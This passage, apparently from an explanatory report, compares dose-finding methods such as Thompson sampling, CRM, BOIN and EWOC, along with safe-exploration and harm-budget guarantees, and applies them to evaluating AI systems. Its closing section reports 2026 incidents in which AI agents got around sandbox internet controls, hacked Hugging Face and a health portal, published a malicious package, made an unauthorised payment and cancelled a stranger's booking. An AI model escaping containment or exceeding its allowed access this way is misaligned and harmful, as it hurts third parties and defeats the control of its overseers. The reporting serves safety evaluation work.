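| 9: 0.01, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | dose 5 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 26 | 18 |

Two of TS_A's five wins are by a tenth of a point, while three of its four losses are by more than seven points. Averaged over the nine scenarios, the CRM is right in 55.6% of trials, TS(0.05) in 56.4%, plain Thompson sampling in 54.3% and TS_A in 53.9%. TS_A's advantage is in allocation. It overdosed fewer patients than the CRM in every scenario where overdosing was possible.

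This caution can make TS_A less accurate at finding the MTD. In scenario 2, TS_A finds it in 44% of trials and the CRM in 54%, even though the physicians' guesses are almost exactly right, which should help every design that uses them. TS_A gives dose 6, which causes a toxicity in half of patients, to fewer than half as many patients as the CRM does. It therefore collects less data on the highest doses, and it selects dose 6 as the MTD in about 14% of trials, compared with 6% for the CRM.

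TS_A's largest advantage, in scenario 3, may be a software artifact. The CRM selects dose 1 there in 9.6% of trials, although that dose's toxicity is only 1%. In scenario 9, where dose 1 has the same toxicity, this happens in 1.9% of trials. These rates are close to the chances of completing a six-cohort start-up phase without any toxicity, which are 10.6% in scenario 3 and 2.3% in scenario 9. After such a start, the CRM should select the highest dose. But if all the estimated toxicities are so close to zero that the computer treats the doses as tied, it may select the first one on the list. Without those trials, the CRM would have done about as well as TS_A.

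Scenario 6 shows how easily the two definitions of the target get mixed up. Aziz and colleagues mark dose 4 as correct, and it is the highest safe dose, with a toxicity of 0.25. But they define the MTD as the dose with toxicity closest to θ, which is dose 5 at 0.33. The CRM beats all the Thompson variants in this scenario whichever dose counts as correct.

None of the nine scenarios has a toxicity above θ at every dose. Aziz and colleagues tested that case in separate simulations with 60 patients and θ = 0.35. These simulations also measured whether the drug worked, and they allowed the admissible set to become empty. When toxicities ran from 0.50 to 0.89, TS_A stopped without naming a dose in 99.5% of trials. When only the lowest dose was within the limit, at 0.25, it still stopped in about half the trials. Aziz and colleagues accept either stopping or recommending that dose, because it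 was not very effective, but an evaluator of an AI intervention would lose a usable level by stopping.

### Thompson sampling without a curve

Kojima combined Thompson sampling with the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design, which doesn't require a model of the dose-toxicity curve. In the ordinary BOIN design, the investigator compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with a fixed interval around θ, which runs from 0.236 to 0.358 for θ = 0.30. The next cohort gets the next higher dose if the rate is below the interval, the next lower dose if it is above, and the same dose if it is inside.

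In Kojima's version, the investigator draws a toxicity rate from the posterior of each dose given so far. If any draws land inside the interval, the next cohort receives the dose with the highest such draw. Kojima ran 10,000 simulated trials in each of six scenarios, again with six doses, 36 patients and θ = 0.30.

The plain version never found the MTD more often than ordinary BOIN. When the MTD was dose 6, the plain version found it in 17.4% of trials, compared with 48.9% for BOIN. A dose with three patients and no toxicities has a 17% chance of producing a draw inside the interval, so the trial repeatedly drops back to mild doses. The plain version gave dose 1 to twice as many patients as BOIN did.

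Redrawing any value more than 0.05 from the observed rate removes most of this randomness. The restricted version beat BOIN when the MTD was dose 4, 5 or 6 (53.8% against 48.9% for dose 6), but did worse when it was dose 1, 2 or 3. Kojima argues that this is a good trade because the MTD in real trials is usually in the middle of the range or above. But the restricted version also pushes doses upward. When the MTD was dose 1, it gave about 14 of the 36 patients a higher dose, compared with 11 under BOIN.

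Kojima also tried using the observed rates directly, with no random draws. This beat BOIN in the same three scenarios, but by a smaller margin. In the keyboard design, a close relative of BOIN, neither version of Thompson sampling improved on the original in any scenario. So these simulations give little evidence that random draws improve dose finding in trials of this size, with or without a curve.

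### Use in real trials

As of December 2026, no published phase I trial appears to have chosen its doses by Thompson sampling on toxicity, though researchers have continued to propose designs. For example, *Multiarmed Bandit Designs for Phase I Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Jin, Pang and Alemayehu, 2023) introduces one for trials that record several types of toxicity.

Bandit ideas have reached later-stage trials. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) describes 15 trials that drew on them, including two that chose doses adaptively. ASTIN, a phase II stroke trial, tested 15 doses and a placebo, and used an algorithm to reassess the doses daily. The trial moved up to the highest doses, found no benefit and stopped after 966 patients. AWARD-5 tested seven doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Every two weeks it revised its randomisation probabilities to favour doses that scored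 well on an index of blood sugar, weight loss, heart rate and blood pressure. Both doses it selected later reached the market.

These trials show that investigators and regulators can work with adaptive dose allocation, but the trials mainly tested for benefit. ASTIN had about 27 times as many patients as each trial Aziz and colleagues simulated.

Trials that adapt to their results may be scarce partly because of an early trial of heart-lung support for newborns, according to *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*. Its adaptive rule, which was not a bandit algorithm, produced an extreme imbalance between the treatments and a long controversy over what the results meant.

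### What monotonicity saves

Simulations like these fix the number of patients and count the errors. Garivier and colleagues instead fix the tolerated chance of error, δ, and ask how many samples a method needs. They prove that any method that keeps its chance of error to δ, whatever the true toxicities are, needs on average at least

T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

samples. The second factor is about 1.76 when δ is 10%, whatever the doses are. The first, T*, is the characteristic time, which measures how hard the problem is. It depends on the true toxicities and the threshold:

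1/T* = max over w of [ min over λ of Σ w_k (μ_k − λ_k)² / 2 ]

μ_k is the true mean toxicity of dose k, and w_k is the share of samples that dose receives. λ is an alternative set of means under which a different dose would be correct. A sample at dose k provides more evidence against an alternative when λ_k is further from μ_k. The minimum corresponds to the alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum to the division of samples that works best against it. T* is larger when the average sample provides less evidence.

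Monotonicity helps because a method that can assume toxicity rises with dose doesn't need to rule out any alternative λ that breaks this order.

Garivier and colleagues work out a case with two doses, whose means are 2 and 4. The means are averages of normally distributed measurements with variance 1, not probabilities. The goal is to find the dose whose mean is closest to the threshold, and the best strategy is to give each dose half the samples.

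If the two doses have means of 2 and 4 and the threshold is 1, the first dose is closest. Without monotonicity, the hardest alternative puts both means at 3, where the second dose is about to become the better one. Each mean has moved by 1, so the evidence per sample is 1²/2 = 0.5 and T* is 2. With monotonicity, the second dose can't drop below the first, so it can become the closest only if both means fall until the threshold lies halfway between them, at 0 and 2. Each mean has then moved by 2, so the evidence per sample is 2²/2 = 2 and T* is 0.5, which means monotonicity cuts the required number of samples to a quarter.

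If the threshold is 2.5 instead, the first dose is still closest, but the answer changes if both means fall by 0.5, to 1.5 and 3.5. These means are still in increasing order, so monotonicity doesn't rule them out, and T* is 8 with or without the assumption. With two doses, monotonicity never lowers T* when the threshold lies between the two means.

With more doses, the saving depends on how many of them are close to the right answer. Garivier and colleagues ran an algorithm designed to approach the bound, with δ set to 10%:

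| Mean toxicities | Threshold | Average samples without monotonicity | Average samples with monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 5 | 1 | 4,119 | 611 |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 1.55 | 3,098 | 3,072 |

In the first row, four doses lie slightly above the threshold. Without monotonicity, the algorithm has to distinguish 1.1 from 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 separately. Assuming monotonicity gives it the order of those doses in advance, and it needs 85% fewer samples. In the second row, the hard part is comparing the doses on either side of the threshold, and knowing their order doesn't help.

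The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no results and the highest safe level. The earlier example, with a limit of 0.30 and harm rates of 0.25 and 0.33 at levels 2 and 3, needed at least about 1,100 runs. With monotonicity, this minimum stays the same however many levels lie above level 3. Without monotonicity, the evaluator also has to check that each higher level is unsafe. Checking three more levels with harm rates of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 adds only about 110 runs, because levels so far over the limit take few runs to rule out. Checking two levels closer to the limit instead, at 0.34 and 0.35, adds about 780.

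Monotonicity therefore saves the most when harm rises slowly near the limit. When harm rises steeply, an evaluator could drop the assumption and test every level with about a tenth more runs in total. But those extra runs would be at the most dangerous levels, so the assumption can still be valuable for avoiding them.

### Why only the neighbours count

Garivier and colleagues show that when toxicity rises with dose, the best division of samples for finding the MTD uses only the MTD and the doses directly above and below it. Suppose dose 3 is the MTD, but under an alternative set of toxicity means it would be dose 5. If the means move gradually from their true values towards that alternative, they reach a point where dose 4 is the MTD before they reach one where dose 5 is. That intermediate point is closer to the truth and so harder to rule out. Enough evidence to rule it out is also enough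 to rule out the more distant alternative.

This result holds only as δ approaches zero. An investigator doesn't know at the start which three doses matter and has to use some samples to find out. When δ is tiny, the final comparison takes so many samples that this search adds a negligible share to the total. Garivier and colleagues expect the number of doses to still matter at ordinary values of δ, but they have not proved it.

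Even their own algorithm still samples the distant doses. After t samples, it gives priority to any dose that has received fewer than √t − K/2 of them, where K is the number of doses. With six doses, each dose, including the most toxic, must have about three samples after 36 patients and 97 after 10,000 runs.

### The cost of continuing to search

An evaluator may also want to limit the harm done during the search. Bandit researchers measure such harm as regret. Here, the regret from one run is the difference between the harm rate of the level used and that of the right level, and total regret is the sum over all runs.

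Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits*, derive lower bounds on total regret when harm rises with level. If the target is the highest level under the limit, their bound depends only on the level directly above it. Let k be the highest safe level. In the long run, an algorithm that performs well whatever the true harm rates are must have a total regret of at least about

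ln(n) × (p_{k+1} − p_k) / kl(p_{k+1}, θ)

after n runs. A good algorithm spends nearly all its runs at level k, so it learns whether level k is safe at no extra cost. It can find out whether level k + 1 is also safe only by running it. Higher levels drop out of the bound because monotonicity makes them unsafe whenever level k + 1 is.

The bound also means that the algorithm can never completely stop testing the unsafe level. If level k + 1 has a harm rate of 0.40 and the limit is 0.30, the algorithm has to run that level about 410 times in 10,000 runs and about 610 times in a million. If the harm rate is 0.33, it has to run that level about 4,400 times in 10,000. These figures are approximate because the bound is exact only as the number of runs goes to infinity. An evaluator can avoid running the unsafe level this often by stopping the search and accepting that the answer may be one level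 too low.

Varude and colleagues propose algorithms whose regret approached the bounds in simulations of a million rounds with ten arms, but they have not proved that the algorithms reach the bounds. The algorithms all begin by trying every arm once, including the highest, which would be unacceptable in a drug trial.

### Algorithms built only to minimise error

Sequential Halving, which tests all the remaining doses equally and then discards the half furthest from θ, has the opposite priority. It aims only for a correct final answer, so a patient on a lethal dose costs the algorithm no more than any other patient. Aziz and colleagues prove that its chance of error is at most

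9 log₂K × exp(−n / (8 H log₂K))

where H is large when several doses are almost as close to θ as the MTD is. The exponential form looks strong, but with the toxicities of scenario 4, H is 300. The bound then guarantees an error rate of 10% only with about 34,000 patients.

The algorithm gives dangerous doses too often because it has to test every dose before it can discard any. In scenario 4, the first round alone puts 6 of the 36 patients (17%) on doses above the MTD, and later rounds add more. TS_A puts a slightly smaller share than that on such doses over the whole trial.

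Small samples make this worse. With two patients per dose in the first round, the observed toxicity rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Of these, 0.5 is closest to the target of 0.30, so the algorithm ranks a dose that harmed one of two patients above a dose that harmed neither. Dose 6 in scenario 4, with a true toxicity of 0.53, has a 50% chance of harming exactly one of two patients, compared with 42% for the MTD and 18% for dose 1.

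A larger trial removes this distortion but not the overdosing. With six doses, the first round always assigns one eighteenth of all patients to each dose, so an evaluator with 10,000 runs would do about 555 of them at the highest level, however dangerous it was. Under Independent Thompson Sampling, the number of runs at a wrong level grows only with the logarithm of the total.

Aziz and colleagues expect other algorithms for identifying the best arm to have the same problem. These algorithms have to sample the best arm's rivals many times, even when they use Thompson sampling. *Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes one that looks for the most effective option within a safety limit. In a simulation based on data from an arthritis drug trial, with four doses and a placebo, it gave about half of its samples to the best dose, close to the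 calculated optimum of 49.9%, and the rest to the alternatives. Aziz and colleagues suggest building monotonicity into such algorithms, so that they could rule out the highest doses without first giving them to patients.

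## How is the search kept from going too high?

In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, the admissible set, rather than the random draws, kept patients off toxic doses. Other researchers have designed methods around such limits. Some methods limit the chance that the next dose is too high, some limit the chance of giving an unsafe dose at any point in the search, and some limit the total harm.

### Escalation with overdose control

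Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) dates from 1998 and starts from the posterior distribution of the MTD. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, define the MTD as the dose with a toxicity probability of exactly θ. They let the dose take any value in a range, so if toxicity rises steadily, this is also the highest safe dose. The next patient receives the dose x for which

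P(MTD < x, given the data) = α

Here α is the chance of overdosing that the investigators accept, for example 0.25. In statistical terms, x is the α-quantile of the posterior.

The rule follows from a decision about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the loss from giving dose x is

- α × (MTD − x) if x is below the MTD
- (1 − α) × (x − MTD) if x is above the MTD

Let F(x) be the posterior probability that the MTD is below x. Raising x slightly adds 1 − α per unit to the loss if x is already too high, and saves α per unit if it is too low. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

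(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α

The loss falls while F(x) is less than α and rises afterwards, so it is smallest where F(x) = α. A dose 10 mg too high counts three times as much as a dose 10 mg too low when α = 0.25, and 19 times as much when α = 0.05.

Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a 1999 trial of the cancer drug R115777, with θ set to one third. Doses could range from 60 to 600 mg/m², the prior for the MTD was uniform over that range, and α started at 0.3. If the first patient has no toxicity at 60 mg/m², the second patient receives 222 mg/m², nearly four times as much. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) point out in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* that clinicians may find this jump too large so early in a trial. After 33 patients, the posterior median for the MTD was 328 mg/m², but the 95% interval ran from about 160 to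 536 mg/m².

By then the investigators had gradually raised α to 0.5. Starting low guards against large overdoses while little is known, and raising α later brings the trial to the MTD faster. But if α rises on a fixed schedule, the dose can go up right after a toxicity. Wheeler and colleagues prevent this by raising α only after a patient has had no toxicity. At α = 0.5, an overdose counts no more than an underdose of the same size, so an evaluator who treats θ as a ceiling would do better to keep α low throughout.

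When only fixed doses are available, investigators can round down to the next available dose or round to the nearest one. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) recommends rounding down when safety has priority. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the cancer drug ceritinib in which investigators chose the largest dose with less than a 25% probability that its toxicity exceeded 33%.

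An evaluator could apply the ceritinib rule to the earlier example, which has four levels of tool access and a 10% limit. After ten runs at level 1 with no harmful outcomes, level 2 has a 13% chance of exceeding the limit and level 3 has a 35% chance, so the evaluator does the next runs at level 2. If two of ten runs at level 2 have harmful outcomes, its chance of exceeding the limit rises to 30%, and the evaluator returns to level 1.

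The standard version of EWOC assumes that the lowest dose is safe, because its prior excludes toxicity probabilities above θ at that dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko recommend stopping if the first patient has a toxicity. After the first patient, however, the model can never show that every dose is too toxic unless the evaluator widens the prior.

### How much depends on the curve

*GUIP1* interprets α as a limit on the expected share of patients who receive a dose above the MTD. This is correct on average over the curves that are plausible under the prior. For any single true curve the share can be higher, especially if the model can't fit that curve.

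Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, combined EWOC with five models and tested them in simulations on seven curves. Toxicity was a continuous score, and a score of 3 or more counted as dose-limiting. The true MTD was always 50, on a dose range of 5 to 80, with θ = 0.10 and α = 0.05. Each trial had 45 patients in cohorts of three. The first cohort received a dose of 6, and the dose could rise by at most 3.5 per cohort and could never go down. The last dose given was the MTD estimate.

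Three of the models assume a particular shape for the curve, such as a straight line or a power curve. The other two use Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up 200 simple step functions and can fit almost any shape. iBART fits the trees without constraint and then replaces each fitted curve with the closest one that never falls, while mBART uses only trees whose output never falls. The table gives the average number of toxicities per trial and the average error in the MTD for four of the models, over 100 trials per curve.

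| True curve | Straight line | Power curve | iBART | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34; 1.2% | 0.20; 1.8% | 0.03; 4.0% | 0.06; 3.2% |
| Piecewise linear | 3.86; 10.0% | 3.86; 10.0% | 2.02; 3.0% | 2.02; 3.0% |
| Quadratic | 5.21; 10.0% | 0.93; 0.6% | 0.39; 1.2% | 1.05; 1.2% |
| Square root | 0.00; 20.1% | 0.11; 6.9% | 0.03; 9.5% | 0.06; 8.7% |
| Sigmoid | 4.73; 10.0% | 0.12; 1.6% | 0.14; 1.7% | 0.53; 1.4% |
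| Exponential | 5.67; 10.0% | 3.97; 2.2% | 0.72; 1.1% | 2.24; 1.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.00; 16.5% | 0.03; 9.4% | 0.02; 8.9% | 0.04; 7.9% |

All the true curves are monotone, so the straight-line model's failures come from assuming a linear shape. When the true curve steepens with dose, as the quadratic and exponential curves do, the model takes the trial to 55, the highest dose the rules allow. When the true curve flattens, the trial ends at about 40. The tree models avoid the worst errors in both directions, but they are less accurate than the straight-line model when the true curve is linear.

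On the piecewise linear curve, each of the five models gave six patients, or 13%, a dose above the MTD in every trial, although α was 5%. The first of these overdoses happened while the dose was still rising, so the rule against lowering the dose can't explain it. The models overestimated the probability that the next dose was safe.

Six is also the most that the rules permit. The dose starts at 6 and rises by at most 3.5 per step, so it can reach only 48 by the thirteenth cohort, and only the last two cohorts can receive more than 50. Lee separately tested larger caps on the step size for the straight-line model on a linear curve, where the model has the right shape. The average number of patients above the MTD rose from 0.4 with a cap of 3.5 to 2.5 with a cap of 7 and 3.3 with a cap of 10.5. Part of the low overdosing in the main experiment is therefore due to the cap, not EWOC.

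### When the dose can't go back down

The never-go-down rule can make the target unreachable. If the current dose is x and H cohorts remain, the final dose must lie between x and x + 3.5H. A trial can't return to the MTD after passing it, and may run out of patients before reaching it if the dose pauses along the way. For example, after 33 patients and a current dose of 36, four cohorts remain and the trial can just reach 50. If the next cohort stays at 36, the highest possible final dose is 46.5, an error of at least 7%. When Lee cut the trials off at 30 patients, both tree models ended at 37.5 in all 700 of their trials, because the rules allowed nothing higher.

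The rule can also override EWOC. If new data push the chance of overdosing at the current dose above α, EWOC would lower the dose, but the rule keeps the trial at the current one. An evaluator has little reason to adopt such a rule, because they can usually take a tool away or reload an earlier version of a model.

Investigators who can't return to a lower dose can reduce the risk of going too high by planning ahead. Lee tested a method that simulates the rest of the trial for up to five candidate doses, then gives the dose with the smallest expected loss. With a cap of 10.5, this cut the average number of patients above the MTD from 3.3 to about 0.2, but raised the error in the MTD from 0.8% to 2.3%.

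### Never giving an unsafe dose

The EWOC guarantee depends on the prior. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) aims for a guarantee that holds for every true curve meeting certain conditions. The paper calls an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never gives an unsafe dose during the search. The paper's goal is to find the most effective of several drugs, but its method for raising the dose also works for a single drug.

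The algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, needs a starting dose that is known to be safe and a limit on how steeply risk rises. If the investigators choose the dose units so that risk rises by at most 1 per unit, the update is

next dose = current dose + (θ − estimated risk − ε)

The algorithm first takes enough samples at the current dose for the estimated risk to be within ε of the true risk, with high probability. The true risk is then at most the estimated risk plus ε, so the increase in dose is no larger than the true gap between the current risk and θ. Since risk rises by at most 1 per unit of dose, the risk at the next dose can't exceed θ.

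Suppose an evaluator knows that each additional tool raises an agent's failure rate by at most one percentage point, and the limit is 10%. If the estimated failure rate is 4% and ε is 2 points, the evaluator can safely add four tools. With δ = 5%, the formula that Wang and colleagues use requires about 6,300 runs for the first such estimate. That is far too many for a phase I trial but may be feasible in software.

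Monotonicity alone would not justify that step, because it doesn't limit how much risk rises from one dose to the next. Risk could be 1% at one dose and 90% at the next and still be monotone. The safety proof uses only the limit on steepness. The algorithm uses monotonicity to determine which way to move to approach θ.

The limit on steepness is hard to justify on a ladder with a few large steps. If the next level could add up to five percentage points of risk and the maximum acceptable failure rate is 10%, the evaluator must show that the current level's failure rate is at most 5% before moving up. If the current level's rate were 6%, the search would end there, even if the next level's rate were only 7%.

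Wang and colleagues also found that an algorithm limited to safe doses can't always finish the task. To rule out a drug, it needs an upper bound on how effective that drug could be at a safe dose. If the only assumptions are monotonicity and limited steepness, it can get this bound only by testing a dose at or slightly above the limit. They therefore let the algorithm test doses with a risk of up to θ + ε_safe. The user chooses the margin ε_safe, and a smaller margin makes the search slower.

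An earlier method, SafeOpt, does not require monotonicity. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) instead assumes that the unknown function is smooth and models it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt also needs a known limit on how steep the function can be and at least one known safe input. It expands the safe set outward from there. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that SafeOpt may never reach the best option if an unsafe region separates that option from the starting point.

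Monotonicity removes this obstacle, because every dose below a safe one is also safe. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) prove that their algorithm can find approximately the entire safe boundary when the function rises with a safety variable such as dose. In simulations with 3 to 20 drugs, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many samples as SafeOpt, and neither algorithm gave an unsafe dose.

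### A budget for total harm

An evaluator may care more about the total harm done during the search than about the harm at any single level. For phased software releases, Li and colleagues set a budget for total harm and require that the chance of exhausting it stays below δ. They measure harm by how much worse the exposed users do overall than they would have done with the old version, so gains for some users offset losses for others.

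Their method divides the risk among the stages of the release. Each stage t gets a tolerance Δ_t, and the number of exposed users must satisfy

P(total harm reaches the budget by the end of stage t, given the data so far and that it had not done so before) ≤ Δ_t

If this holds at every stage, the chance that the budget lasts is at least (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T). The tolerances must make this product at least 1 − δ.

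In one simulation, each of ten stages has 500 users, and at most half of them can receive the new version. The budget is 500 units of harm and δ is 5%, which gives a tolerance of about 0.5% per stage. The prior allows for large harms, so the method gives the new version to only 13 users at the first stage. At the second stage, it gives it to 250 users, the maximum, if those 13 do one unit better on average than users of the old version, and to about 140 if they do one unit worse.

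The budget ran out in about 1.2% of 5,000 simulated releases. Results were similar for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with occasional extreme values. The method predicts the next stage from the earlier ones, so it failed to control the risk when the new version became worse at every stage.

This failure matters when an evaluator raises the intensity between stages, because monotonicity then implies that each stage is at least as harmful as the one before, and that kind of trend broke the method. The stage-by-stage condition allows any definition of harm, so the evaluator could keep the condition but predict harm from a curve that rises with intensity.

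In the four-level example, suppose the budget is ten harmful outcomes, two have already occurred, and the next batch may have at most a 1% chance of exhausting the budget. The evaluator can do ten runs at level 2, which have about a 0.05% chance of exhausting it, but not ten runs at level 3 (1.7%) or 20 runs at level 2 (7%).

Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of Thompson sampling. If q is the posterior probability that the new version is better, this version exposes a share of users equal to

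q^c / (q^c + (1 − q)^c)

where c is a tuning parameter. With q = 10%, the share is 25% for c = 0.5, 10% for c = 1 and 1.2% for c = 2. In their simulations, the release started too aggressively when c was small and went too slowly when c was large, and spending did not respect the budget. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the formula contains no budget. But it does show that tuning c is a poor substitute for one.

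### Three different guarantees

| What the method limits | Methods | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior chance that the next dose is too high | EWOC | the prior and the model of the curve |
| The chance of ever giving an unsafe dose | SafeBAI-Monotonic, SafeOpt | a safe starting dose and a known limit on steepness |
| The chance that total harm exhausts a budget | phased release | accurate predictions of harm at the next stage |

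None of these guarantees implies the others. Lee's trials choose a new dose up to 14 times, so limiting the chance of an overdose to α = 5% at each choice only limits the chance of overdosing at least one cohort to 70%. An algorithm that never leaves the safe levels can still cause a lot of harm, since 10,000 runs at a level with a 10% failure rate produce about 1,000 harmful outcomes. A budget of ten harmful outcomes would allow nine runs at a level that always fails.

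When harms differ in size, an evaluator also has to decide whether to limit the average harm or the harm of each individual outcome. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) points out that higher doses can make outcomes more variable, so a dose with an acceptable average can still occasionally cause a catastrophe. Its algorithm limits the chance that the harm in any single round exceeds a threshold.

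Plain Thompson sampling gives only a weak form of the EWOC guarantee. Given the data, the level it draws and the true best level are two independent draws from the same posterior. The drawn level is as likely to be too high as too low, so the chance that it is too high is always below 50%. In the four-level example, this chance is 36% after the first ten clean runs. The 36% is an average over the possible draws. Level 4, which the algorithm chooses about a third of the time, has a 66% chance of being too high.

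TS_A caps this chance for each dose separately, but only at 80%. An evaluator could get the EWOC guarantee while still randomising by lowering the cap to α and applying it to the chance of exceeding θ.

Thompson sampling doesn't limit the chance of ever running an unsafe level. The lower bound by Varude and colleagues suggests that no adjustment to the draws could change this without making the search less efficient, because an algorithm with low regret has to keep testing the level above the limit.

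Thompson sampling does not limit total harm, but an evaluator can add a harm budget without changing how the algorithm chooses levels. After each draw, the evaluator calculates how many runs at that level the remaining budget allows, and draws again if it allows none.

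## What changes when the subject is an AI system?

Someone evaluating an AI intervention still has ordered levels and a yes-or-no outcome, but can't assume any of the other conditions of a phase I trial. In a phase I trial, investigators tolerate toxicity in about three patients in ten. They treat a few dozen people whose results don't affect one another, and they know which dose each person received. Human biology also stays the same from one trial to the next.

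### A much lower limit

An AI developer might set the target rate θ at 0.001 instead of 0.3. Even that allows an average of ten harmful outcomes a day from an agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day.

Suppose an evaluator does n runs at one level and none is harmful. If the true harm rate were θ, the chance of this result would be (1 − θ)ⁿ. Once that chance is 5% or less, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below θ. This requires

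n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ)

For small θ, the number of runs needed is about 3/θ, so a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many runs. A plan that allows one harmful outcome needs more runs than one that allows none.

| Target rate θ | Runs needed with no harmful outcome | Runs needed with one harmful outcome | Chance that a level at half the limit has no harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 14 | 23% |
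| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 22% |

A level whose true harm rate is half the highest acceptable rate, θ, fails the zero-harm test more than three times in four. When θ is 0.001, a level needs a true harm rate of about 1 in 28,000 to pass nine times in ten.

Cohorts of three are too small to be useful at this limit. If a level has a harm rate of 10%, a hundred times the limit, three runs will all be harmless 73% of the time, and the evaluator would usually move up a level.

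Monotonicity reduces the number of runs needed, because 2,995 clean runs at level 3 also clear levels 1 and 2. It is less useful for predicting toxicity at the next level up. If every run so far has been clean, the data put an upper bound on the toxicity rate at the tested levels but provide very little information about how steeply it rises with intensity. The estimate for the next level then comes mostly from the prior.

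### Sealed tests and live tests

In a sealed test environment, or sandbox, a harmful outcome uses up little more than computing time, so the evaluator has no ethical reason to avoid high intensities and does better to test every level. Doing so measures harm across the whole range, which lets the evaluator check whether harm rises with intensity instead of assuming it.

When tests use live tools or real users, each harmful outcome hurts someone, so it matters how the evaluator divides the runs among intensity levels. Suppose the evaluator has five levels and 1,000 runs. The table compares spreading the runs evenly over all five levels with spreading them evenly over the lowest three.

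| Level | Harm rate | Harmful outcomes, all five levels | Harmful outcomes, lowest three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | about 61 | about 9 |

The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, but can use an adaptive method to learn in relatively few runs that level 4 is dangerous. Twenty runs at that level produce 1.6 harmful outcomes on average, and at least one 81% of the time.

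Neither plan is large enough to certify level 2 reliably. If θ is 0.01, level 2 is the highest safe level, but the even spread gives it 200 runs, fewer than the 299 required. The second plan gives it 333 runs, which is enough only if none is harmful, and that happens 19% of the time.

An evaluator can combine the two kinds of test by measuring the whole toxicity curve in a sandbox, then using the measured rates as the starting guesses for a cautious live test. This works only if the sandbox is really sealed.

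### The incidents of 2026

Several sandboxes failed to contain AI systems in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most elaborate case. In July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. There had been warning signs in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared software server, and on 26 May an agent used that server to reach the internet.

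After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in a later assessment. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

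The phase is less clear for the breach of Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which happened in June and became public in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed both public and non-public files. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a health research task, which could describe a test, a training run or ordinary use.

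*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader scored that task, which suggests the model was being trained or tested. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes six cases that arose in training and evaluation, all with unreleased models.

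Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a case from ordinary use. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to cancel a stranger's place.

Most of the documented incidents happened during testing or training, but this doesn't show that ordinary use is safer, because developers searched their test records especially closely. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by the independent evaluation organisation METR, takes 21 of its cases from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on new models. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

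Harm may also be greater in tests, because testers in some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, as OpenAI (2026) explains in a post about incidents at two outside testers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. The same tools with and without safeguards are therefore different intensity levels, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

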